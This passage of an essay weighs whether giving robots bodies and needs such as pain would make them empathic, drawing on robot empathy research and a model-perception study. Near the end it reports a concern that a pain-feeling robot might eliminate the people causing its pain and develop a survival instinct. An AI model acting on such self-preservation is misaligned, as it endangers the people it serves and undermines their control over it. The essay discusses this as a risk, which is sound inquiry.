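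They base part of their case on models' trouble with human movement. People shown about a dozen dots on the joints of an otherwise invisible body see a person at once. Gemini 2.0 identified the dots as a constellation, and later models recognised the figure but still made mistakes when it was turned by 20 degrees. Since the models improved without acquiring any internal needs, their early failure may have had more to do with their training on images than with the lack of a body.

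Researchers have been building some form of empathy into robots since the 1990s, according to Lim and Yalçin. Kismet, an early example, couldn't hold a conversation, but it responded to people with fitting postures, tones of voice and facial expressions. People preferred a later robot, iCat, when it showed empathy, and empathic behaviour could make them interact for longer. But the behaviour had to suit the occasion. Players found it odd when MAX, an animated character, cheered because they had beaten it at a game.

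Most of these systems simulate the outward signs of empathy, and much of the evidence is about whether people liked them. Like high ratings for a chatbot's sympathetic letter, this is weak evidence of care, because a robot can make a sad face without giving anything up.

A robot called Leonardo learned from a person's tone of voice that a Cookie Monster toy was bad and a Big Bird toy was good. Lim and Okuno (2015) built a robot with physical states and an artificial insula, named after the brain region that responds to one's own pain and to other people's. The robot learned from caregivers who praised, scolded and comforted it, somewhat as a child learns from its parents. Lim and Yalçin explain that, with an artificial insula, a low battery and a stuck wheel would both feed into one central distress signal, instead of each triggering its own warning light. The robot could learn to connect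 this signal with the expressions of the people around it.

Machines that respond to their own physical condition already exist outside simulations, from the Roomba to Lim and Okuno's robot. Kadambi and colleagues also mention soft robots with sensors for their internal state, and homeostatic systems that can act on their own, though these don't use language models. None of these examples shows whether such a machine would put a stranger's needs first, and Lim and Yalçin themselves doubt that a fixed list of bad states and matching reactions amounts to feeling.

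### Whether a body brings a model closer to people

The strongest argument for giving an AI a body is that it could learn what people leave out of their writing. A robot in the room could see that a patient is grey and sweating. If it helped him sit up every day, it might learn that he stiffens before he cries out, which he would probably never think to write down. It could also learn the effects of its own actions, for example by feeling how hard it can pull on his sleeve before the fabric tears.

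A little evidence suggests that this kind of information helps. Cui and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol made better decisions when it could see how a danger developed. It scored 57.4 per cent when shown a series of images leading up to the decision and 43.1 per cent when shown only the last one. Weaker models gained much less. But a camera on the wall could have provided the same images, so the improvement doesn't depend on having a body that can break or go hungry.

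Having needs might even make a robot worse at understanding people, because its needs would differ from ours. Motors overheat, so a robot with a drive to stay cool would do best in a cold room. The man with the stone may have a fever and be shivering under two blankets. If the robot used its own state as a guide to his, as the perception-action account says people do, it would open the window. A chatbot would not make this mistake, because it has no temperature of its own to project onto him. Lamm and colleagues' volunteers made a similar mistake about needles.

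A robot that needs cold could still learn that people need warmth, just as people who can't feel pain learn that others do. It would be relying on what it had learned about people, much of it from text, and not on any likeness between its body and theirs. For a robot's body to supply that likeness, engineers would have to copy human needs quite closely, including some that are useless to a machine, such as the need for sleep and the needs that come from having kidneys.

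Kadambi and colleagues are more hopeful. They suggest that people and models could become coupled systems, each sensitive to the other's internal state, and that safety might emerge from this. But a robot could monitor the man's temperature and act to bring it down without having to regulate a temperature of its own. Giving it that need would sometimes put its comfort in conflict with his.

Lim and Yalçin worry that a robot that could feel pain would have a reason to get rid of whatever caused it, which might be the people who wanted its empathy. It might also develop something like a survival instinct. The pain-steering experiments on language models give this worry some support, although those models weren't trying to escape anything.

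They also ask whether building such a robot would be wrong in itself, because it might amount to inflicting pain. Defenders of vulnerability, including Kadambi and colleagues, could reply that some pain is worth causing if it makes powerful machines care about us. That reply works only if pain would make them care, and so far only coupling has produced anything like that effect. The practical benefits of pain are easier to get in other ways. A temperature sensor and a rule for shutting off a motor can keep a robot from burning itself out, and the Roomba already returns to its charger without feeling pain.
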